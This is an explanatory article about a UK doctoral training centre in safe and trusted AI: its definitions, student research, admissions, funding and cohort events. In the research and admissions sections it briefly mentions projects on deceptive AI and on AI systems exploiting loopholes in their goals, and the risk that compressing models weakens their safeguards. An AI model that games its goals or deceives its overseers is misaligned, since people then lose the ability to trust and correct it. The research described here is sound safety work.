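# The PhD Training Programme of the UKRI Centre for Doctoral Training in Safe and Trusted AI

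## What the centre is and what it means by "safe and trusted AI"

The UKRI Centre for Doctoral Training in Safe and Trusted Artificial Intelligence (STAI) is a four-year PhD programme in London. King's College London leads it in partnership with Imperial College London, and UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the country's public research funder, pays for it. Its students work on AI systems whose behaviour someone can vouch for and whose decisions people have reason to trust. The first students started in September 2019.

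A centre for doctoral training (CDT) is a British way of organising PhDs. In an ordinary UK PhD, a student joins a department, works on one thesis with one or two supervisors, and has few other obligations. In a CDT, the funder gives a university or group of universities a single grant covering several years of entry. Students who enter in the same year form a cohort. They train together, share lab space and go on retreats, but each writes a separate thesis. The rules for part-time students show the difference. *Apply Now*, a 2024 call for applicants from the centre (which publishes as "STAI CDT"), required part-time students to commit at least half of full-time hours and attend every compulsory session, even outside their usual hours. The centre directed people whose jobs ruled this out to the ordinary part-time PhD at King's.

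STAI's funding came from a £100 million round for AI centres that UKRI dates to 2018 and that the universities announced in February 2019. The round paid for 16 centres at 14 universities, which UKRI expected to train around 1,000 students over eight years. Outside partners added £78 million and the universities £23 million. Most of the centres focused on a branch or application of AI, such as healthcare, music, speech or environmental risk, while STAI focused on a property that AI systems ought to have. The centre at Bath, for accountable, responsible and transparent AI, was the most similar to STAI in this respect.

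King's College London's *King's to share in £100 million investment in AI* (2019) describes the founding plan for five cohorts over five years, with around 65 students in all. STAI CDT's *UKRI CDT in Safe and Trusted AI Welcomes its fifth cohort* (2023) reports that the fifth cohort, of 20 students, arrived in October 2023. The 2024 call was for aligned students, who join the training but are funded elsewhere. Each student registers at King's or Imperial, depending on the main supervisor, and can use the resources of both. Michael Luck, a dean at King's, was the founding director. Elizabeth Black later took over. She also led the 2023 outline bid for a centre with "Responsible" added to the name, a bid listed in UKRI's *Summary of Successful Outline Proposals* (2023).

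### From confidence to well-placed confidence

The UKRI Centre for Doctoral Training in Safe and Trusted AI (STAI) has to define "safe and trusted AI" before it can say which theses belong there. Its definition has changed since 2019, mostly in the part about trust.

In the February 2019 announcement, "safe" meant that someone could provide some assurance about a system's behaviour, and "trusted" meant that people could have confidence in its decisions and the reasons for them. By December, King's College London's leaflet *UKRI Centre for Doctoral Training in Safe & Trusted AI* defined a safe system as one with "some assurance about the correctness of its behaviour" and a trusted system as one in which "the average user can have confidence". The new definitions left out the reasons for decisions and added "correctness". The addition matters because behaviour can only be correct relative to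 a statement of what the system should do, which somebody has to write. The word "some" leaves the strength of the assurance open. A proof would qualify, and so, presumably, would a bound on a probability or a long run of passed tests.

The December 2019 wording was still in use on 9 November 2021, in a call for applicants that Meroño Peñuela (2021) posted to a public mailing list. The call described the centre's methods as "model-based AI", as the 2019 texts had. The next call from Meroño Peñuela (2022), on 6 May 2022, had "trustworthy" in place of "trusted", "well-placed confidence" in place of "confidence", and "symbolic" in place of "model-based". Neither call includes a reason for the changes. The centre still has "Trusted" in its name, and the list of training activities on STAI CDT's *PhD programme* page still includes "model-based techniques".

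Confidence is the user's attitude, and a developer could raise it with a friendlier interface, or with explanations that sound good but have little to do with how the system reached its decision. The system would then count as more trusted under the 2019 definition. Whether that confidence is well placed also depends on the system. Passengers may distrust a braking controller that engineers have verified thoroughly, and people may rely on a fluent chatbot that gets medical facts wrong.

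The current definition on the STAI CDT home page requires that the *average user* be able to have *well-placed* confidence. This combines the two earlier definitions, so it is harder to meet than either. An engineer can get such confidence from the output of a verification tool, but most users can't read that output. They need the assurance in some other form, perhaps an explanation they can follow or a regulator they have reason to believe. The May 2022 call had replaced the average user with "we", which left out this difficulty.

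### What the symbolic methods contribute

Symbolic AI reasons over explicit, readable models such as rules, logical formulas or plans. Data-driven AI, mainly deep learning, learns patterns from data and stores them as numerical weights that people can't read as statements. Under both names, the centre has argued for symbolic methods on the same grounds, that a program can check an explicit model against a requirement, the result also applies to solutions derived from the model, and a person can follow the steps.

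The new name may simply have been clearer. In machine learning, "model" had come to mean the trained network. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error, "model-based" means only that the program has some model of its surroundings, which can be a neural network.

The founding text listed six research areas. Verification checks mathematically that a model of a system meets a stated requirement, while testing runs the system itself on chosen inputs. Together they provide most of the assurance about how the system behaves. Logic provides a language for expressing requirements and a system's knowledge in a form that a program can reason from. Planning finds a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. Because the planner derives the sequence from an explicit model, the plan is correct by construction, at least to the extent that the model is correct.

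The other three areas relate more to trust. Argumentation and dialogue present the reasons for and against a decision, which a user can inspect and dispute. According to the student profiles of STAI CDT, Madeleine Waller, of the 2021 cohort, uses argumentation to explain how a method checks training data for bias. Norms are explicit rules about what a system may or must do inside an organisation, and provenance is the record of where data came from, which lets someone trace an anomaly to its source. Human-oriented AI covers collaboration and communication between people and machines, including when people want an explanation from a robot.

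An invented example puts several of these together. Suppose a delivery robot may collide with something on at most 1% of its trips. It has two routes. The short one has 4 steps with a 0.5% risk of collision at each, and the long one has 8 steps with a 0.1% risk at each. If the steps are independent, the risk for a whole trip is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the risk per step and n the number of steps:

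- short route: 1 − 0.995⁴ = 1.99%, which fails the requirement;
- long route: 1 − 0.999⁸ = 0.80%, which passes.

A planner given the requirement picks the long route, and a verifier can confirm that choice. A user who wonders about the detour can be told in one sentence that the short route was too risky.

Suppose that someone has waxed the floor and the true risk on the long route is 0.2% per step. The trip risk becomes 1 − 0.998⁸ = 1.59%, well over the limit. The calculation was correct, but the guarantee was about the model. It applied to the robot only while the figure of 0.1% was about right, and any risk above roughly 0.126% per step would have broken it. The user who accepted the explanation therefore had misplaced confidence in the robot.

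The claim that symbolic AI is safer depends on having a good model, and one of the centre's first students examined it. STAI CDT's *Nandi Schoots' paper on the safety properties of inductive logic programming* (2021) describes how Schoots and co-authors compared deep learning with inductive logic programming, a method that learns logical rules from examples, on properties such as robustness to changed inputs, ease of verification and interpretability. They concluded that the logical method could satisfy many of these properties in its home domains, and suggested a hybrid in which it would write specifications for other machine-learning systems. The restriction to home domains matters because the systems that worry people most tend to deal with images, free text and crowded streets, where nobody knows how to write the rules down.

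### A shield built on a learned model

A student paper from 2023 shows how the idea works in such a setting. In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns to collect as much reward as it can, but it can earn a high average reward and still occasionally do something terrible. Classical shielding addresses this symbolically. Engineers write an abstract model of the environment's safety-relevant behaviour, compute in advance which actions could lead to a violation, and block them. This gives strong guarantees, but no such model exists for most real environments.

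*Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2023) replaced the hand-written model with a learned one. Alexander Goodall was a STAI student, and he and Belardinelli presented the work at the European Conference on Artificial Intelligence. The method still needs a requirement in logic, such as "no collision, and if the light is red, stop", and labels that indicate whether the agent's present state meets it. A neural network called DreamerV3 learns how the environment works from the agent's own experience, so nobody needs to know this beforehand.

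Each time the agent proposes an action, the shield uses the network to simulate 512 possible futures and counts the share that look free of violations. If the share is at least 99%, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, a backup policy trained only to avoid violations chooses a different one. The simulations run for 15 steps, and a learned estimate of later danger extends the look-ahead to 30. The actual target is a 90% chance of no violation within the look-ahead, and the threshold adds 9 percentage points to allow for error in estimating that chance.

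Goodall and Belardinelli also proved that (2/ε²) ln(2/δ) simulations are enough for such an estimate, where ε is the acceptable error and δ is the chance of exceeding it. The proof assumes that, in every state, the network's predictions of the next state differ from the truth by at most ε/n, where n is the number of steps ahead. The difference is measured by total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. With the experiment's settings, ε = 0.09 and n = 30, the predictions may be off by no more than 0.003. Even then, the formula guarantees that an estimate from 512 simulations is within 0.09 of the true value only with a probability of about 75%. For a perfect model, the formula is (1/2ε²) ln(2/δ), and the probability rises to about 99.95%. Nearly all the uncertainty therefore comes from the model, and the paper has no measurement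 showing that DreamerV3 came within 0.003 of the truth. Goodall and Belardinelli call the assumption "quite strong" and add that it may only need to hold in the states that matter for safety.

They tried the method on five Atari video games, with rules such as "don't crash the car" or "don't run out of oxygen", and counted every violation over 10 million interactions with each game.

| Game | Violations, DreamerV3 alone | Violations, with the shield | Reduction | Best score, alone | Best score, with the shield |
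|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assault | 18,745 | 12,638 | 33% | 14,738 | 44,467 |
| DoubleDunk | 877,499 | 66,248 | 92% | 24 | 24 |
| Enduro | 167,933 | 132,147 | 21% | 2,369 | 2,367 |
| KungFuMaster | 427,476 | 10,936 | 97% | 97,000 | 117,200 |
| Seaquest | 73,641 | 40,147 | 45% | 4,860 | 145,550 |

The shield reduced violations in every game and barely lowered scores. Goodall and Belardinelli think the small effect on scores is likely due to the choice of games, in which avoiding violations and earning points go together, and they note that this won't always be so. They lacked the computing power to train each agent more than once, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. In Enduro, a driving game, two algorithms with no shield and no model of the game, Rainbow and IQN, crashed less often than the shielded agent (108,000 and 129,012 times), and the researchers could not explain why.

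The method gives "some assurance" of safety in the centre's sense, but 10,936 violations in the best case falls far short of what classical shielding offers, and Goodall and Belardinelli acknowledge that they gave up classical shielding's strict guarantees. They also point out that the method offers few guarantees early in training, when the network has not yet learned much. A follow-up funded by the same grant, *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments* (2024), extended the approach beyond Atari. In both papers the requirement is symbolic and the model is data-driven, so "model-based" in their titles has its reinforcement-learning sense, not the one the centre had in mind in 2019.

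### Language models and the people who use them

More recent student work often has no explicit model of the system. Shahin Honarvar, whose work appears in STAI CDT's *Can we trust AI tools that write code* (2025), built Turbulence, a tool that gives a language model hundreds of small variations on one programming question. A model that understood the problem should solve all of them or none. The language models Honarvar and colleagues tested often solved some and failed others, and none was fully dependable.

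Shuyin Ouyang's benchmark, *DSCodeBench* (Ouyang, Sun and colleagues, 2025), contains 1,000 data-science problems drawn from real code on GitHub. The problems cover ten Python libraries, and each answer is checked with 200 tests by default. GPT-4o, the best of the ten models tested, solved 20.2% of the problems at the first attempt. That figure describes the models of early 2025 and is no guide to current ones. In STAI CDT's *Helping AI Write Better Code* (2026), Ouyang recalls that while the team was building the benchmark, problems that were hard at the start became too easy within months, and the team had to revise it several times in nine months.

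Both projects fit the testing side of the founding area of verification and testing. They provide weaker assurance than the robot's planner did, because a test covers only the inputs that someone tried, while a proof covers everything in the model. However, according to the profile on STAI CDT's *Shuyin Ouyang* page, Ouyang aims to improve the code that language models write by using symbolic, rule-based approaches such as knowledge graphs, which store facts as explicit links between things.

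The research of Ina Kaleva, an aligned student, is further from the founding definition and may be the most useful test of it. For *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026), Kaleva, Zhan and colleagues interviewed 18 people in the United States for 60 to 90 minutes each. All had asked chatbots about sexual and reproductive health. Some lived in states that ban abortion and others in states that allow it. Participants were often unsure or mistaken about what happened to their data. Most accepted the privacy risks because the chatbots were useful, but they were much more wary of asking about abortion, and some feared prosecution. The sample was small and not intended to be representative, so the study cannot show how common these attitudes are.

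The interviews do show people relying on a system they misunderstand, which means their confidence in it is not well placed. They also show a limit in the other half of the definition, assurance about correct behaviour. A chatbot could answer every question correctly, store the conversation as its designers intended, and still put the user in danger if a prosecutor obtained the record. Assurance would not help unless the requirements included the user's legal safety, and interviews are a good way to discover that they should.

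Around a third of the student profiles published by STAI CDT involve symbolic AI, both in the first cohort and among 2024 entrants. They therefore only partly support the idea that the centre began with logic and drifted towards language models. Of eleven profiles from the first cohort, four mention verification, logical rules or symbolic AI as part of the method; others are about value alignment, how users interact with AI, or the behaviour of swarms and crowds. Of twelve profiles of 2024 entrants, four involve something plainly symbolic: temporal logic for shielding, knowledge graphs, structured knowledge for robot planning, and a logical account of how AI systems exploit loopholes in their goals. A fifth, on causality, might also count. This is a crude count of short self-descriptions, and the later group was funded differently.

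The change is more in what the students study. Several of the 2024 projects involve large language models, including research on their internal workings and their use in education, while none of the first cohort's profiles mention them. "Symbolic AI" therefore describes one strong tradition within the centre better than the centre's research as a whole, as was already true in 2019. The admissions rule is closer to actual practice. In the 2024 call, applicants who proposed their own project had to make clear how it was relevant to safe and trusted AI.

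## Selecting students and teaching them alongside the thesis

Applicants to STAI CDT apply for a thesis project and a training programme together, because students start research as soon as they arrive. In the best-documented admissions round, for October 2024, the centre offered at least four studentships at King's. This small round was held after all five cohorts of the founding plan had started, but some of the guidance was older, including an answer in the frequently asked questions dated July 2021.

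### Applying for a particular project

Applicants ranked up to three projects from a list that supervisors had supplied, or proposed one of their own. The list had more than twenty entries, including the verification of autonomous agents, deceptive AI, nanobots that carry drugs to tumours, and robotics and social justice. With so few places, most supervisors on it were bound to go without a student from this round. Applicants with their own idea entered the code OWN-PROJECT and named any supervisors they had in mind, noting whether they had already been in touch, as the UKRI CDT in Safe and Trusted AI explains in *How to make an application to King's College London*. (The centre publishes under its full name as well as the abbreviation.)

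Applicants also wrote a three- to four-page research proposal on their first-choice project. It had to describe the challenges that interested them, review existing research and its gaps, and suggest how to address them. The centre did not ask for a personal statement. Supervisors of the second and third choices read the same proposal and could request another if they were interested, so it served partly as a sample of the applicant's reasoning and writing. Students could adjust the project later only if their supervisors agreed and the work stayed within the centre's focus areas.

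The rule about methods is stricter in the frequently asked questions than in the main call. Proposals that used machine learning were welcome, but they had to be "explicit and clear about their symbolic components" and about how these made AI safer and more trustworthy. Some of the advertised projects had no obvious symbolic component. One was about adding differential privacy to neural networks, which limits what a model reveals about any one person's data. The rule may be left over from an earlier round, or the centre may have given supervisors more latitude than applicants.

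### Degrees, interviews and the international cap

Applicants normally needed a first-class bachelor's degree, the top grade in the British system, in computer science or a related subject such as mathematics or physics. They did not need publications or programming skills, but they had to show enough technical knowledge to cope. Prospects' *UKRI Centre for Doctoral Training*, an undated listing on a careers site, gives a higher requirement of a distinction at master's level. The listing uses the centre's definition of trust from before May 2022, so the centre probably lowered the requirement later. That opened the programme to more people, but someone straight from a bachelor's degree might have had to write a credible research proposal with little research experience.

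King's College London now recruits to another doctoral programme, in safe, trusted and responsible AI, which builds on STAI. According to its *STaR-AI* page, the programme welcomes applicants from a wide range of disciplines, and the specialists behind it come from law and digital humanities as well as informatics.

Applicants in 2024 could add a page about circumstances that had held back their academic record, such as illness, caring responsibilities or time in care. The selection panel took these into account and could ask for evidence, for example proof of eligibility for free school meals.

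After the panel had discussed the eligible applications, supervisors could call applicants for interview. The project's supervisors and a supporting group of academics interviewed each applicant for up to an hour. They asked about the applicant's background, interests, knowledge of AI and suitability for cohort-based training. Applicants might have to read a scientific paper and solve problems, and a supervisor could also set a presentation or a technical test. The centre's directors could then arrange a further interview. An applicant could therefore seem strong for a project but poorly suited to the centre, and the call does not explain how the panel would weigh the two.

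The centre encouraged unsuccessful applicants to use their feedback to improve their proposals and apply again. However, it gave individual feedback only to applicants who had reached the interview stage, and only at the panel's discretion.

International students could make up at most 30% of a cohort, which allows three in a cohort of 13. This was still more generous than in October 2019, when the UKRI CDT in Safe and Trusted AI (2019) advertised funding for home and EU students and for just one international student. A year later, *At least 12 PhD studentships available* (Toni, 2020) advertised funding for home students and "limited funding" for outstanding international ones, and did not mention EU students separately. By 2024, EU citizens without settled or pre-settled status in the UK generally counted as international.

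### What a studentship covers

A studentship pays tuition fees, a tax-free stipend and a research allowance for four years. The expected stipend for 2024–25 was £21,237, including £2,000 for the cost of living in London, compared with around £17,000 in the 2019 call. The research allowance was likely to be at least £2,500 a year, for conferences, extra training and other research costs. The studentship covered international students' higher fees, but they might have to pay for visas, the healthcare surcharge and relocation. Many students also earn money as teaching assistants, though UKRI recommends no more than six hours of paid work a week.

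The telecoms company BT and the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, which is part of UKRI, jointly funded one of the 2024 studentships. It came with an extra £2,000 a year and the chance of a placement at BT, but it was tied to one project and open only to home students.

All the 2024 places were for aligned students, who belong to the cohort and must take part in its training and social activities, as centre-funded students do. People who had already secured their own funding could also apply. Alignment lets a centre keep admitting students after the original grant has funded its last cohort, as long as they have another source of funding.

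### How many students came

The centre originally planned to admit around 65 students in five cohorts, or about 13 a year. Its first call, preserved in ILLC's *Multiple PhD Position in Safe and Trusted AI*, was more ambitious than the later ones, including those Meroño Peñuela circulated in November 2021 and a year later. The intake figures below come from the centre's notices welcoming its second cohort (UKRI CDT in Safe and Trusted AI, 2020), its fourth (UKRI CDT in Safe and Trusted AI, 2022) and its fifth (STAI CDT).

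| Year of entry | Funded places advertised | Students who started |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | up to 15 | not published |
| 2020 | at least 12 | 11 |
| 2021 | at least 12 | not published |
| 2022 | about 12 | 14 |
| 2023 | 12 | 20 |

The eleven student profiles from the first cohort suggest that at least eleven students started in 2019. Adding the three published figures gives 56, and nine more students in 2021 would have brought the total to the planned 65. The 20 students of 2023 are harder to explain. Some may have been aligned students, or the centre may have had places left over from earlier years, but the welcome notice gives only the total.

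### Research from the start, with training beside it

STAI's students are taught while they do their research, so applicants need a project and a supervisor before they arrive. Some other centres use a 1+3 model, in which students spend most of the first year being taught and then do three years of research. In April 2020, seven months after STAI's first cohort started, its members were meeting their supervisors, working on a group project with a company, and attending a journal club and research seminars (UKRI CDT in Safe and Trusted AI, 2020).

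The STAI CDT divides the training into three strands: technical skills, responsible research and innovation, and transferable skills. Responsible research and innovation means anticipating and addressing the social effects of research while doing it. The centre also lists typical activities but does not assign each one to a strand, and some would fit more than one.

The technical training covers model-based techniques for safe and trusted AI. Students also attend seminars and masterclasses on a wider range of topics. They must take core modules and can add others at King's or Imperial. They review their choice with their supervisors before each semester.

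The training in responsible research includes the philosophy and ethics of AI. Christine Aicardi, who taught responsible research to the second cohort, worked in the technology industry for many years before taking a doctorate in science and technology studies, the study of how science and society shape each other. King's College London's *Christine Aicardi* page lists her as lead for responsible research at both STAI and the centre for smart medical imaging. Students also learn to involve the public in their research, and the centre has funding for activities they devise. At the King's Festival of AI in 2023, some students challenged visitors to beat an AI at a video game, and others ran a family workshop called "Fantastic (Artificial) Beasts and Where to Find Them". The news pages of the UKRI CDT in Safe and Trusted AI describe an AI ethics reading group run by two students.

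The transferable skills include entrepreneurship, and diversity and inclusion. The diversity and inclusion training covers mentoring, how diversity affects the way a group works, and how to make research practice inclusive. It could be as directly useful as any technical module to someone planning interviews like Kaleva's.

The centre has published only one first-year schedule, a brief one for the second cohort in 2020–21. In the first semester, students had diversity training, a five-part series on model-based techniques and an introduction to the group project, which continued into 2021. The journal club and Aicardi's training followed in the second semester. This was a pandemic year, and later cohorts may have had a different schedule. The centre has not published a full list of module titles and teachers, the number of teaching hours, the timing of training after the first year, or how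 it assesses the training.

### Working on a partner's problem

First-year students must do a group project with one of the centre's industrial partners, looking for ways model-based AI could make part of the partner's operations safer or more trustworthy. The first cohort worked with Royal Mail, as the UKRI CDT in Safe and Trusted AI reported in *STAI CDT Students Complete Group Project with Royal Mail* (2020). They investigated how AI and telemetry data, the readings that vehicles send back, could make automatic suggestions for new routes more trustworthy when a motorway closes.

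Royal Mail staff came to King's to explain the problem, and the students visited a delivery office in Camden. They finished the project online after the pandemic began and presented their findings to Royal Mail and the centre. Alexander Green, a senior data scientist at Royal Mail, said the students had produced insights and original research that his team would not have had time for. The centre did not report whether Royal Mail used the work. The project was also meant to teach students to manage time, write reports, work with people outside the university and gather requirements. The last of these is probably the most valuable, because any assurance depends so much on the requirements.

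The centre's list of activities also includes a hackathon, a short event at which teams build something based on challenges developed with industrial partners. Its news pages don't report the centre running one. They do cover a two-day hackathon at Imperial in 2024, where Stephen Asiedu, an aligned student, was on an award-winning team, but the technology company Fetch.ai organised it. The drug maker Moderna set the challenge, which was about vaccine hesitancy (UKRI CDT in Safe and Trusted AI, *Stephen Asiedu part of winning multidisciplinary AI hackathon team tackling vaccine hesitancy*, 2024).

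The closest documented event run by the centre itself is a three-day "sandpit" in April 2026, at which students produced research proposals. According to the centre's account, *STAI CDT Sandpit* (2026), experts first explained problems in the communications sector, and second- and third-year students then formed their own teams and spent two days working on ideas. Several teams looked at how chatbots and filter bubbles affect vulnerable people, especially the young. Another started from the more technical problem that compressing AI systems to run on phones can change how they behave or weaken their safeguards. The teams pitched their proposals to judges who included a representative of Ofcom, the UK communications regulator.

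### What the arrangement costs

The part-time rules show roughly how much time the training takes. Part-time students must work at least half time, attend the compulsory sessions, and be in the department regularly during normal working hours. The summer school alone requires three or four full days. A half-time student works about two and a half days a week, so a four-day event takes more than a week and a half of their PhD time. The centre thought it would be very difficult to take part while working more than three days a week in another job, and would not consider anyone in full-time work. It does cover care costs for parents and carers when activities fall outside normal hours.

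The main benefit for full-time students is time for research, which can begin in the first month and continue for four years, less the time spent on training. That time can't be calculated from public information. In the UKRI CDT in Safe and Trusted AI's *Q & A with STAI CDT's first graduate Dr Patrick Henriksen* (2023), Henriksen said that he valued working among so many like-minded people and that the seminars and retreats complemented his research. Avinash Kori, who graduated in 2025, particularly valued the freedom to pursue fundamental questions about how AI represents visual information, according to the centre's *Q&A* (2025). Both had finished successfully and were speaking to the centre's own news page, so their accounts are weak evidence of how other students found the workload.

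The drawback is that students choose a topic before the centre has taught them anything about the field. A student who discovers argumentation or verification in a first-year class has already started a different thesis. Four years is a long time to keep a topic chosen from a project list when a benchmark can become outdated within months, as Ouyang's did.

Supervisors can choose a student for a project they designed, test that student beforehand and start work immediately. But they share the decision with a panel, and some of the student's first year goes to delivery routes and ethics classes. Supervisors also take on more of the teaching, because a new student who has never written a proof or trained a neural network has to learn how while the project is already running.

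## Bringing two universities' students together and placing them outside

STAI students receive their degrees from the university that employs their lead supervisor, so every cohort is split between two institutions. STAI CDT's home page, *Training the next generation of experts*, lists addresses at Bush House on Aldwych for King's and the Huxley Building in South Kensington for Imperial. A student who verifies neural networks in one building and a student who interviews chatbot users in the other have different supervisors and few colleagues in common, so they will form a cohort only if someone arranges for them to meet.

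Other centres had the same difficulty. On 14 July 2022 UKRI gathered representatives of its 16 AI centres to compare experiences before the next funding call. According to the published notes (UKRI, 2022), students had been asking to work from home since the pandemic, or lived far from their centre, which made it hard to build a cohort spirit. The representatives favoured bringing students together early, through journal clubs and retreats. They also worried that supervisors were often unfamiliar with the idea of a CDT or unconvinced by it, and discussed an induction programme for them. A supervisor who cares only about the thesis has little reason to encourage a student to spend three days at a summer school. The notes do not identify which centres had these problems, so they are not evidence about STAI.

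### The retreat and the summer school

STAI's first cohort had about six months together before the pandemic. In April 2020 the centre moved its training online and added virtual coffee breaks. The second cohort's induction that October was online too, with a team game for both cohorts. By October 2023 new students could have their induction in person and then meet the older cohorts at a social at King's.

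The centre had planned a residential retreat for July 2020 but ran it online instead. STAI CDT (2020) describes two afternoons in which every student gave a talk on their thesis and answered questions from the others. On a separate morning, students, directors and office staff reviewed the first year of the programme and discussed the second. The retreat also included a virtual bake-off.

At a later retreat, in July 2023, 41 students from four cohorts spent two days at Cumberland Lodge in Windsor (STAI CDT, 2023). Staff and students built a chain reaction out of scrap across a field. A panel discussed careers in AI, and Francis Rhys Ward, a STAI student, led a tutorial on causality with researchers from Google DeepMind and Oxford. Fifty-two students, including aligned students, attended the retreat the following July (STAI CDT, 2024). Students led discussions on language models as decision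 makers and on identity, privilege and social justice.

Staff of the lodge opened the 2025 retreat with a session on how to disagree well. A panel on the future of AI research, policy and jobs included Cameron Ross, who leads the AI centres programme for UKRI's engineering council (STAI CDT (2025) lists the full panel). Students spent more of the July 2026 retreat on careers, working on their CVs and hearing from engineers at the semiconductor company Arm. In one session, three aligned students asked whether tools for AI safety and fairness can be truly objective (STAI CDT, 2026).

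In its accounts of these later retreats, the centre describes no round of research talks like the one in 2020. With 52 students, 15-minute talks would have taken 13 hours. The centre may have moved the talks to its student seminar afternoons. It listed three of these for February and June 2023, each lasting five or six hours. That would leave the retreat free for activities that need people in one place for two days.

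Turnout at the 2023 retreat seems to have been good. Of the students who had started by then, 41 came, out of about 48 if the first cohort had 11 students and the 2021 cohort filled its 12 advertised places. A similar estimate for 2024 would be unreliable because the first cohort's four years were over and the centre has not published the number of aligned students.

The summer school lasts three days and is open to outsiders. It was held online in July 2021. In *Safe and Trusted Artificial Intelligence 2021*, Oliver Miles (2021), a student at the Horizon centre for doctoral training who attended, recalls tutorials by academics and a session by BT on industrial applications. In July 2023 the school was held at Imperial, with six invited talks on subjects from the verification of neural networks to AI's possible threat to human existence. More than sixty people attended, including some from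 institutions in Austria, Switzerland and India (STAI CDT, 2023).

The July 2025 summer school, also at Imperial, again drew more than 60 people, this time including visitors from the United States. According to STAI CDT's *Safe and Trusted AI Summer School* (2025), the centre organised it with another CDT, on machine intelligence for nano-electronic devices. The programme combined talks with poster sessions. Kate Devlin of King's spoke about working across disciplines, David Parker of Oxford about mathematical methods for making AI safer, and Chenxi Whitehouse of Meta about evaluating language models. Imperial College London's *STAI summer school 2025* page lists a standard ticket at £200.

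Neither attendance figure separates STAI's own students from the visitors, so the summer school is better evidence that the centre can attract an audience than that its cohorts know each other. It does bring King's students to Imperial for three days, and the annual showcase brings Imperial students to King's.

### What students organise themselves

Students have also organised some of the gatherings themselves. Besides the AI ethics reading group, STAI CDT's news pages describe a lunchtime series on identity and social justice that Mackenzie Jorgensen and Gabriele La Malfa ran. Five students from three cohorts organised a research workshop on safe and trustworthy AI in 2022. Two of them, Ward and Henrik Åslund, organised the next one with two of the centre's directors. It took place in July 2023 at a logic programming conference in London and included talks and posters on accepted papers,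 according to STAI CDT's *2023 Workshop on Safe and Trustworthy AI (STAI 23)* (2023). Organising a workshop gives students a reason to work together for months, rather than for the two days of a retreat.

Some of these contacts have led to research. Elfia Bezou-Vrakatseli, Benedikt Brückner and Luke Thorburn, who all entered in 2021, presented a joint paper on the ethics of influence at a European conference on multi-agent systems in 2023. Bezou-Vrakatseli worked on arguments in ethical reasoning, Brückner on the verification of neural networks, and Thorburn on the recommender systems that choose what people see online. Students with such different topics would have been less likely to write a paper together in an ordinary PhD, though they might have met some other way.

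### The sandpit and the showcase

The April 2026 sandpit gave second- and third-year students a reason to work together after they had finished the first-year group project. The centre believed that few people had tried out AI safety research in the sectors that need it, and it chose to focus on communications. After briefings from experts, teams that the students had formed themselves worked on their proposals for two days. According to the UKRI CDT in Safe and Trusted AI, they had to consider equality, diversity and responsible innovation, and whether each idea could become a viable project. The judge from Ofcom then gave feedback from the sector's point of view.

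The format suits a centre whose students have little technical ground in common. The team that proposed to study AI systems compressed for phones could use someone who knows how compression changes a neural network and someone who knows which lost safeguards would matter to users. One drawback of letting students choose their teams is that they tend to pick people they already know, who are often from the same university. At the retreats, staff and students played games in mixed teams, and a centre worried about a split between its two sites could also mix the teams at a sandpit. STAI has not published the make-up of the teams or reported whether anyone took a proposal further.

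The annual showcase followed on 10 June 2026, alongside the showcase of King's informatics department during London Tech Week. Second- and third-year students presented posters and live demonstrations. STAI CDT (2026) reports that over 200 industry partners attended, but King's College London's *King's showcases AI innovations at London Tech Week* (2026) describes more than 200 representatives of industry, government and academia at the whole departmental event. The second description is probably more accurate.

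The centre also held a panel on AI assurance, which means showing that an AI system deserves trust. The speakers came from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, the National Physical Laboratory and the trade association techUK. They discussed what organisations should do first to show that their systems are trustworthy, where current practice falls short, and how to develop sound evidence and standards. The panel took place under the Chatham House Rule, which lets listeners repeat what they hear without saying who said it. The centre published the questions but not the answers.

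Visitors voted for the best poster, and Akchunya Chanchal won with research on how AI systems classify images. Chanchal and co-authors had found that some of the highest-scoring models made decisions more rigidly or narrowly than others, so a benchmark score alone could be a poor guide to which model to use. Chanchal said explaining the work to technical visitors and then to business visitors had been a useful challenge.

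### How much time the events take

| Event | Year | Days | Students involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retreat | 2025 | 2 | all cohorts |
| Summer school | 2025 | 3 | all cohorts, with outsiders |
| Sandpit | 2026 | 3 | second and third years |
| Showcase | 2026 | 1 | second and third years presenting |

These four events total 9 days, or about 4% of a 220-day working year. The total combines events from 2025 and 2026, so it describes a typical year only if the centre runs all four every year. A first-year or final-year student who attends only the retreat and the summer school spends 5 days at them, or about 2% of the working year.

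The total leaves out all training without published dates, including the modules, the journal club and the first-year group project. It also leaves out conferences with other centres, such as the two days in Bath in October 2025 that STAI CDT (2025) reported. The big events take little time from the thesis, but on the more than 200 remaining working days, students from the two universities may not see each other unless they share a lab, a reading group or a paper.

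### Placements

A placement takes a student away from both the thesis and the cohort, usually for months. STAI CDT lists "internship opportunities" with partner organisations among its typical training activities, but does not say that students have to take one. When asked in the 2024 call how much it helps students get internships with partners, the centre replied that it works with partners and others to advertise openings. Even the BT studentship, which offered a placement, had no stated requirement to take it.

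Several problems reported at the July 2022 meeting might make a centre hesitate to promise more. Companies had made commitments at the start and then not kept them, and the centres could not enforce them. Intellectual property was a continual problem. A company may want to keep confidential what a student needs to publish in a thesis, and UKRI noted that centres struggled with such questions without specialist support. Students did not want to lose momentum in their research, and international students had visa difficulties.

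UKRI's rules on stipends during internships were also unclear, and some students suspended their stipend while others did not. A student who suspends the stipend during a six-month paid internship may be able to draw that money later, while one who keeps drawing it has six months' less funding for the thesis. The representatives wanted UKRI to promote students to companies, especially small and medium-sized ones, for example with a brochure. These complaints came from across the 16 centres, and the notes don't show how many centres shared each one.

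The placements that STAI students have described in most detail were outside the centre's industrial partners. Several were at the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, whose Enrichment Scheme takes doctoral students from UK universities for six or nine months. Two STAI students won places for 2023–24, and *King's PhD students awarded places on the Turing Enrichment Scheme* (King's College London, 2024) announced three for 2024–25. The scheme is competitive, so the centre can encourage students to apply but can't guarantee them a place.

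Students' work there varied widely. In STAI CDT's *Q & A with Anna Gausen and Madeleine Waller on their experiences* (2024), Gausen describes co-authoring a report on the risks of generative AI to safety and security, then staying on as a research associate for a follow-up project. Waller reviewed workbooks that explain AI to policymakers, focusing on the one about explainability, the subject closest to her thesis. She also enjoyed joining a different cohort, with students from across the UK and Norway.

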